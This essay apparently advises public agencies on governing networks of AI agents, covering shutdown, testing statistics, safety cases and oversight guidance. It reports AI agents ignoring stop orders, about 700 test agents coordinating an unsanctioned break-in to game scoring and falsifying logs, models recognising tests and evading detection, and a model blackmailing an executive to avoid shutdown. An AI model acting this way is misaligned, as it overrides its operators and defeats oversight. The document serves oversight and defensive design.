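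A stop signal has to reach every agent below the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator passes the signal to its sub-agents. This fails if the orchestrator has crashed or an attacker controls it, so a safer design would have the platform keep its own record of which agent started which and send the signal itself.

The signal also has to end the process, because a message asking a model to stop may have no effect. In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting," but it began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. Refusing a single request is even less likely to stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents respond to a refusal by looking for another way to complete the task, as their developers intended.

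Next, the agency looks for agents still running. If the log lists 43 instances that the network started and 41 have confirmed that they stopped, staff have to find the other two. One may have crashed, and the other may still be running on a different server. Cancelling the network's credentials limits what a missing agent can do. Staff also have to clear queued messages and scheduled jobs, either of which could restart the work. They cannot stop an agent that belongs to the tax authority, so the two organisations need to agree beforehand whom to call.

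Stopping halfway leaves claims in different states, and each needs its own remedy.

| State of the claim at 14:00 | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Agents have read records but written nothing | Starts the claim again later |
| An agent has recorded an assessment | Marks it void and keeps it on file |
| An agent has prepared a payment | Cancels it |
| The bank has sent a payment | Contacts the tenant, and an officer decides whether to recover the money |
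| The tenant has received a refusal | Sends a correction and reopens the claim |

An agency can reverse more of its mistakes if it delays their effects. If the agency holds all payments until 17:00, a supervisor who stops the network at 14:00 can cancel every payment prepared that day. Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the power to roll back such staged actions, stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and switch to manual working.

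Four reviewers cannot do the work of 200 agents by hand, and tenants' rent is still due while the agents are stopped. The agency should therefore decide in advance which claims staff will process first, for example those of tenants facing eviction. It should also let supervisors pause only the payments agents while the others keep gathering records, because supervisors who can only switch off everything may hesitate too long.

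### Time limits and caps on numbers

Any search will miss some agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend that agents shut down automatically after a set time. They also recommend that the platform limit how many agents can run at once and how much computing they can use. Without a cap, the number of agents can grow quickly. If an orchestrator starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, after five generations of sub-agents the network has 364 agents, including the orchestrator.

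Together, the limits put a ceiling on the damage after a failed shutdown. If at most *N* agents can run, each lasts no longer than *T* hours and takes at most *r* actions an hour, and no new agents can start, then they can take at most

*N* × *T* × *r*

further actions. For 40 agents that last up to half an hour and take up to 30 actions an hour, this is 600. The calculation depends on the platform enforcing all three limits, and on the agents being unable to start replacements.

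A short time limit also interrupts legitimate work. An agent waiting for an employer's reply may expire with the claim half finished, and the agency then has to clean up as it would after a shutdown. If the harness saves the agent's notes and passes them to a new copy, the work can continue, but so can any unwanted task written in those notes. A person should probably approve the restart of any agent that has run out of time more than once on the same claim.

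### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be unable to communicate, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research.

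The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they looked for a way to make the scoring software record a pass. One agent came to coordinate much of the work, though nobody had appointed it as an orchestrator. It issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest.

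Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This figure covers only agents already working with the group, and the agents that communicated were a minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

The incident shows that agents can form a network their operator did not design, and that a request from one agent can spread through hundreds of others without an outside attacker. An organisation therefore has to test whether its agents are isolated and watch for communication between them, because a review of each agent's assigned task would not reveal a joint project. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained entries agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. This strengthens the case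 for keeping logs where agents cannot reach them.

Several conditions of this incident do not apply to a benefits agency. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents' tasks were to break into software. A housing network would normally use a released model with its safeguards on, and it would have much less reason to attack another organisation. One incident also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs.

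The impossible tasks are more relevant to ordinary casework. A claim may require a signature from a landlord who has disappeared, and an agent that can't finish without the signature may look for a way around the rule. The agency should accept "cannot complete" as a proper result and send the claim to an officer.

Activity in the attack dropped sharply on 12 July after many agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified. This does not show that stopping the coordinators would have stopped the attack. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, and the attack had by then produced little that helped with the scoring, so the agents may have been abandoning it anyway.

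The investigation itself gives some evidence of how well agents can check other agents. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues still say they could not have covered so much material in that time without AI. An agency investigating a smaller incident should have people read the decisive passages themselves.

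### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advice on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages and uses "super intelligence", now the government's preferred term for AI. Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which companies test AI.

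| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Make staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

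Much of the detail would suit a housing network. Organisations should restrict agents to intended communication channels, decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and build ways to block or end agents' activity quickly. They should also hold drills and assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. Johnson reports that the three bodies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart work, and caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI.

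But the practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They "may also apply to deployers", but they don't directly address agencies that buy a finished model. Some would need adapting for such agencies. For example, a benefits agency is already part of the government, so it would have to work out which office to notify.

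The practices also cover less than their title suggests. They concern "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction. The payslip error would not count either, since every agent stayed within its limits. An agency would need to stop the network and correct the results in all of these cases, so it should have the same shutdown procedure whatever the cause.

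NIST is working on some of these gaps. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include updating its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do.

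## Testing a network of agents before it is deployed

A shutdown limits the damage after a network has gone wrong, but an agency can find many faults earlier by testing the network before any tenant's rent depends on it. A good result is evidence only about the network tested, in the conditions of the test, and both can soon change.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an imaginary retailer with two agents. One must keep products in stock, and the other must minimize the money tied up in unsold goods. The first orders three months of extra stock. The second delays the orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for any order over $10,000, and the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999.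 The retailer loses its bulk discounts and runs out of some products while overstocking others, even though each agent meets its own target.

Agents that do their jobs well when tested alone can conflict when they work together. For example, a benefits agency could tell an assessment agent to finish claims within five days and a fraud agent to send back any claim with a missing document. The assessment agent might then close returned claims and open new ones to restart the five-day limit.

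Reid and colleagues examine six kinds of failure: conflicting goals, cascading errors, misleading messages, faults that similar models share, agents that conform to one another's mistakes, and agents that make wrong assumptions about what the others know.

Nobody can test every interaction, even in a small network. If any agent can pass work to any other, a network of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) directed links, so ten agents have 90. Those ten agents can produce 10 × 9³ = 7,290 sequences of three handoffs, and 590,490 of five. Each sequence can carry countless different messages, and an agent's response also depends on what it has received before.

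The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that can help testers decide where to look. They start from a harm, such as a wrongful refusal, and work out which instructions or reports could cause it if missing, wrong or late. In the housing network, this would quickly lead them to the message about the tenant's income.

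### How small changes make old results unreliable

Reid and colleagues consider an agent effectively a different one if a developer rewords its prompt or gives it a new tool. They suggest rewording prompts during testing without changing their meaning. If the network then behaves very differently, the agency knows its earlier results depended on the exact wording of the prompts.

Replacing the model behind one agent in a network of ten affects 18 of the 90 links, or a fifth. But about half of the possible sequences of five handoffs involve that agent, so the agency has to test the whole network again. To keep the testing manageable, it can run a fixed set of test claims automatically after every change and repeat the slower tests only for large changes, such as a new model.

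Changes at a partner organisation are harder to manage. If the tax authority's agent answers questions about income, the tax authority can replace that agent's model without telling the benefits agency. The two bodies could agree to announce changes in advance and give each other a test version.

### From component tests to limited use

Reid and colleagues recommend testing first in simulation, then in a sealed test environment, then in a pilot, and finally in monitored deployment, so that faults appear while their effects are still small and reversible. An agency could test the housing network in six stages.

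| Stage | What the agency does | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Gives the records agent payslips with different layouts, pay periods and missing edges | Whether handoffs work |
| Simulation | Runs the whole network on invented claims and copies of the databases | Whether real claims are messier |
| Planted faults | Deletes a pay period from a message, or disconnects a register halfway through a claim | The effect of faults nobody thought of |
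| Adversarial testing | Has testers try to divert a payment | What a better-funded attacker could do |
| Trial without power to act | Runs the network on real claims while officers decide them as usual | How people respond to the network's output |
| Limited use | Lets the network prepare a small number of simple claims for officers | How it performs with less supervision |

Component tests should reflect the agent's job, because an agent that scores well on a general benchmark may still have a specific weakness. For an agent that reads business forecasts, Reid and colleagues suggest varying the style and image quality of the charts, and writing the same quantity as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00". Payslips vary in similar ways.

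Simulation lets testers watch a fault develop over many exchanges, but its simplifications can hide faults. An agent with only three tools in the simulation may choose correctly among them but badly among the 30 it has once deployed. A short run may end before agents begin to adapt to one another.

The agency can plant faults to measure how much harm one error causes. Reid and colleagues would insert a single misread order into an imaginary supply chain, add up the resulting cost of materials, overtime and shipping, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its origin. The benefits agency could enter a monthly wage as a weekly one in 50 invented claims, then count the wrongful refusals and note which agent caught the error in the rest.

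For adversarial testing, Reid and colleagues suggest withholding information from one agent, giving two agents contradictory goals or inserting an agent that malfunctions. The testers should be independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet, or should at least have an incentive to find real faults. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend generating several responses to the same prompt.

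When the network is tested without power to act, its answer on a claim will sometimes differ from an officer's, and either may be wrong. A second officer should therefore judge these claims without knowing which answer came from the network. The trial cannot show how the network would handle a tenant's reply to its letter, because the network sends no letters during the trial.

A pilot exposes the network to real replies, but Reid and colleagues point out that close supervision can hide problems that emerge when people step back. The agency should reduce supervision gradually and keep measuring the network's performance. It should also compare the network with existing staff and with a single agent, since a network that makes few errors may still do no better than either.

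### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the network handles 300 independent test claims without a wrongful refusal. If its true rate of wrongful refusals is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 1%, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore give 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a bound of roughly 3/*n*. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

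The true rate may be far below 1%. But if the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out about 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. A harm that happens once in 10,000 claims has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 trials. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the agency runs ten test claims 30 times each, it learns a lot about those ten claims but little about others. If each claim either always passes or always fails, the bound for new claims is about 26%, the same as for ten trials.

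Overall results can hide failures in a small group. If 2% of tenants have three employers, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the network handles all six correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for that group is about 39%, so the agency should test many more of these claims than a random sample would contain.

These bounds do not apply to attackers, because the calculation assumes that future claims will resemble the tested ones. If an attacker finds a weakness that only one ordinary claim in a million would trigger, they can trigger it every day.

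A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The trials then measure how often it fails in tests, and more trials of the same kind will not show how often it fails in use. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that partly translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognised safety tests more often than their written answers showed. A trial on real claims gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, although a payment system that never pays anyone could still be a clue.

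Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor to allow for such differences. If the simulated rate is 0.5% and the factor is four, the agency would plan for 2%. If the test produces no failures, multiplying the observed rate would still give zero, so the agency should apply the factor to the upper bound of 1%, which gives 4%. The factor is a judgement, and the agency should explain why it chose four rather than ten.

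### Authority to operate and NIST's overlays

In the US government, staff choose security controls for a system from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, put them in place, and have assessors check them. A senior official then uses the results to decide formally whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an authority to operate. Staff continue to monitor the system, and a major change can require a new decision.

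The catalogue covers information systems in general. NIST plans to adapt it for AI systems through control overlays, which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that tailor a standard baseline. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance, and set values that the catalogue leaves open. For a network of agents, an overlay could extend the least-privilege control to require that a sub-agent's scope lie within the orchestrator's. It could also list what the log must contain for each handoff.

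NIST has not yet drafted the multi-agent overlay. Its August 2025 concept paper listed multi-agent systems among five proposed uses. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish its first draft overlay, for one of the five, early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no newer draft at the beginning of December. NIST had renamed the project in October to match the government's new term for AI.

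Each agency must therefore still adapt the catalogue to networks of agents on its own. An overlay would save work and make agencies' decisions easier to compare. It would not add another approval process, because NIST intends overlays to work with an organisation's existing controls and risk programme.

Even a finished overlay would cover only part of what the housing network needs. NIST's overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but an assessment agent could meet every one of those controls and still guess a pay period. An authority to operate is therefore not evidence that a network decides claims correctly or lawfully. The official should also authorise the network as one system, because if each agent is approved separately, nobody might be responsible for assessing the links between them.

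### A short safety case

An official who has to accept the risk needs to see how the test results support the decision. A safety case sets this out in a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each part. For the housing network, the main conclusion might be that it can safely prepare up to 50 claims a day for six months, all from tenants with one employer, while officers make every decision.

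| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely recommends a wrongful refusal | None in 300 independent claims during the trial without power to act | A new model, or claims with irregular pay |
| Officers catch most remaining errors | They caught 54 of 60 planted errors | A target that leaves 90 seconds for each claim |
| The network cannot pay anyone without approval | The payments agent has no permission until an officer grants it, and testers could not get around this | A new tool with its own permission to pay |
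| The agency can stop the network and reverse its actions | In a drill, staff stopped every agent and cancelled the day's payments | An agent that another organisation controls |

The network would prepare about 6,500 claims in six months. With the 1% upper bound in the first row, these could still include as many as 65 wrongful recommendations, so the case depends heavily on the second row. Staff can use the last column after deployment. For example, if the vendor updates the model, they know that the evidence for the first row no longer applies and that they should return to the trial stage.

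A safety case can become a collection of favourable results, because the people who write it usually want the system to go ahead. Someone else should be responsible for finding the missing evidence and have the authority to delay approval.

### Vetting agents like staff

Governments already have methods for deciding whom to trust with sensitive work. Graves proposes applying counterintelligence, the work of finding spies and disloyal insiders, to AI agents that have trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what officials believe. Under this proposal, a bad answer alone would be an accuracy problem rather than a counterintelligence one.

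Graves begins with a June 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email account. Claude found that an executive planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. Anthropic had designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, and in May 2026 it reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graves cautions against taking much comfort from this, because an intelligence agency would also have to worry about subtler misuse, such as an agent leaving certain reports out of a summary.

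Several counterintelligence practices apply well to AI agents. Agencies periodically recheck cleared officers, and Graves would do the same with models. Agencies also assess the damage after discovering a spy. If an AI agent has distorted analysis for six months, the vendor can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which reports the agent influenced and which decisions relied on them. To do that, the agency must have recorded which agents contributed to each report.

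Past spy cases also show that passing a check proves little. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying inside the CIA. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and the FBI identified him through a Russian source rather than routine monitoring. These cases are a reason to limit an AI agent's access even if it has passed every test.

Other parts of vetting do not apply to AI agents. Investigators look for debts, foreign contacts and other pressures on a person, and a model has no equivalent. Checking an officer every few years can be useful because people change slowly. But a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps the same login, so the agency has to repeat its checks after each change as well as on a schedule.

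An agency can also test an agent in ways it can't test an officer, by pausing it, copying it, and putting it in the same tempting situation a thousand times. Researchers can also partly inspect a model's internal activity. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, for example, Anthropic's tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. But an agency that uses a model through a vendor's service will usually depend on the vendor for such inspections, so it also has to decide how far to trust the vendor.

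### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A vendor can limit what its models will do for a government, and in 2026 such limits led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

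In February and March, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government made the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

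In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside one designation. According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. In her order, Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority gave three main reasons for finding such a risk:

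- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had left the department unsure that it would work as needed.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

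The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer, who supported the department in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot depend on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

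On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice Congress required, though the majority had found the notice prompt and fair. Notice & Comment points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

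The two rulings can both stand for now because the government treats the designations as separate actions under separate laws, but they give very different accounts of why the government acted. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

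Testing can address part of the dispute between the two sides. Before signing a contract, an agency can run the tasks it plans to give a model, record which ones the model refuses, and negotiate over those. The department is reasonable to worry about refusals during an operation, because one refusal can stop a whole chain of agents. Two of the judges were also concerned that Claude is opaque and unpredictable, but Axios notes that opacity is not unique to Anthropic's models, so opacity gives little reason to exclude one supplier and keep another.

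Tests give much weaker evidence about whether a supplier might secretly alter a model later. They also cannot prevent the sudden loss of a supplier. If every agent in a network runs on one company's models and the agency is ordered to stop using that company, it must replace all the models at once, and its earlier test results no longer apply. An agency that cannot tolerate an interruption should keep a second version of the network that runs on another company's model and test it as thoroughly as the first.

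### How much evidence to wait for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published guidance that groups the risks of agents under privileges, design, behaviour, structure and accountability, and gives advice for each stage from design to operation. It advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, expand agents' access in phases and withdraw it after failures. Until standards and testing methods mature, it says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

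This caution comes partly from doubts about testing itself. According to the guidance, it can be nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security because current evaluations only partially reflect real conditions and small changes in wording can alter their results.

CIA director John Ratcliffe argued for moving faster in a speech on 30 June. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said, because no such approach exists. According to the CIA's text of the speech, acquiring a new technology used to take up to 24 months, and a security assessment took at least nine more, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* similarly argues that intelligence agencies manage serious risks all the time and that failing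 to innovate is itself a risk to national security.

The National Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, helped write the Five Eyes guidance. But in June the department opened the way for wider use of AI in choosing battle targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Under the department's revised principles, AI would initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people now take the first step.

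The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to start where a failure would do little harm. They do not ask for an approach free of risk, which Ratcliffe rightly says does not exist. The lack of a risk-free option also does not show that any particular network is worth its risk. Ratcliffe's figures support a better argument, that slow testing can give false assurance because the vendor may replace a model before a nine-month assessment of the network is finished. But skipping a stage of testing loses safety evidence, unlike buying software faster, and Ratcliffe did not say how much of the time saved came from each.

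Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice rules out most of the work for which intelligence and benefits agencies want networks. The guidance does not account for this drawback, and delay harms people too. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 3% of claims and take eight weeks to decide, while tests indicate that a network would wrongly refuse at most 1% and take one week. Keeping the present service would then also harm tenants. The agency would still have to consider attacks on the network and any group of tenants for whom it does worse, and 300 trials without a failure would not be enough to assess either.

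Agencies can learn a good deal by testing networks before they choose between these positions. A benefits agency could test a network on invented claims, and the CIA could test one on old questions with known answers, on an isolated system with no power to act. The CIA's trial would still expose sensitive files to the agents, so it would go beyond the Five Eyes advice, but isolation would limit the harm.

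The case for waiting is strongest when an agent would gain the power to do something irreversible. An agency that holds payments until an officer checks them in the evening can take some risks and correct its course, as Ratcliffe proposes. It cannot correct its course after a network has revealed an informant's identity or started an attack on the wrong target.
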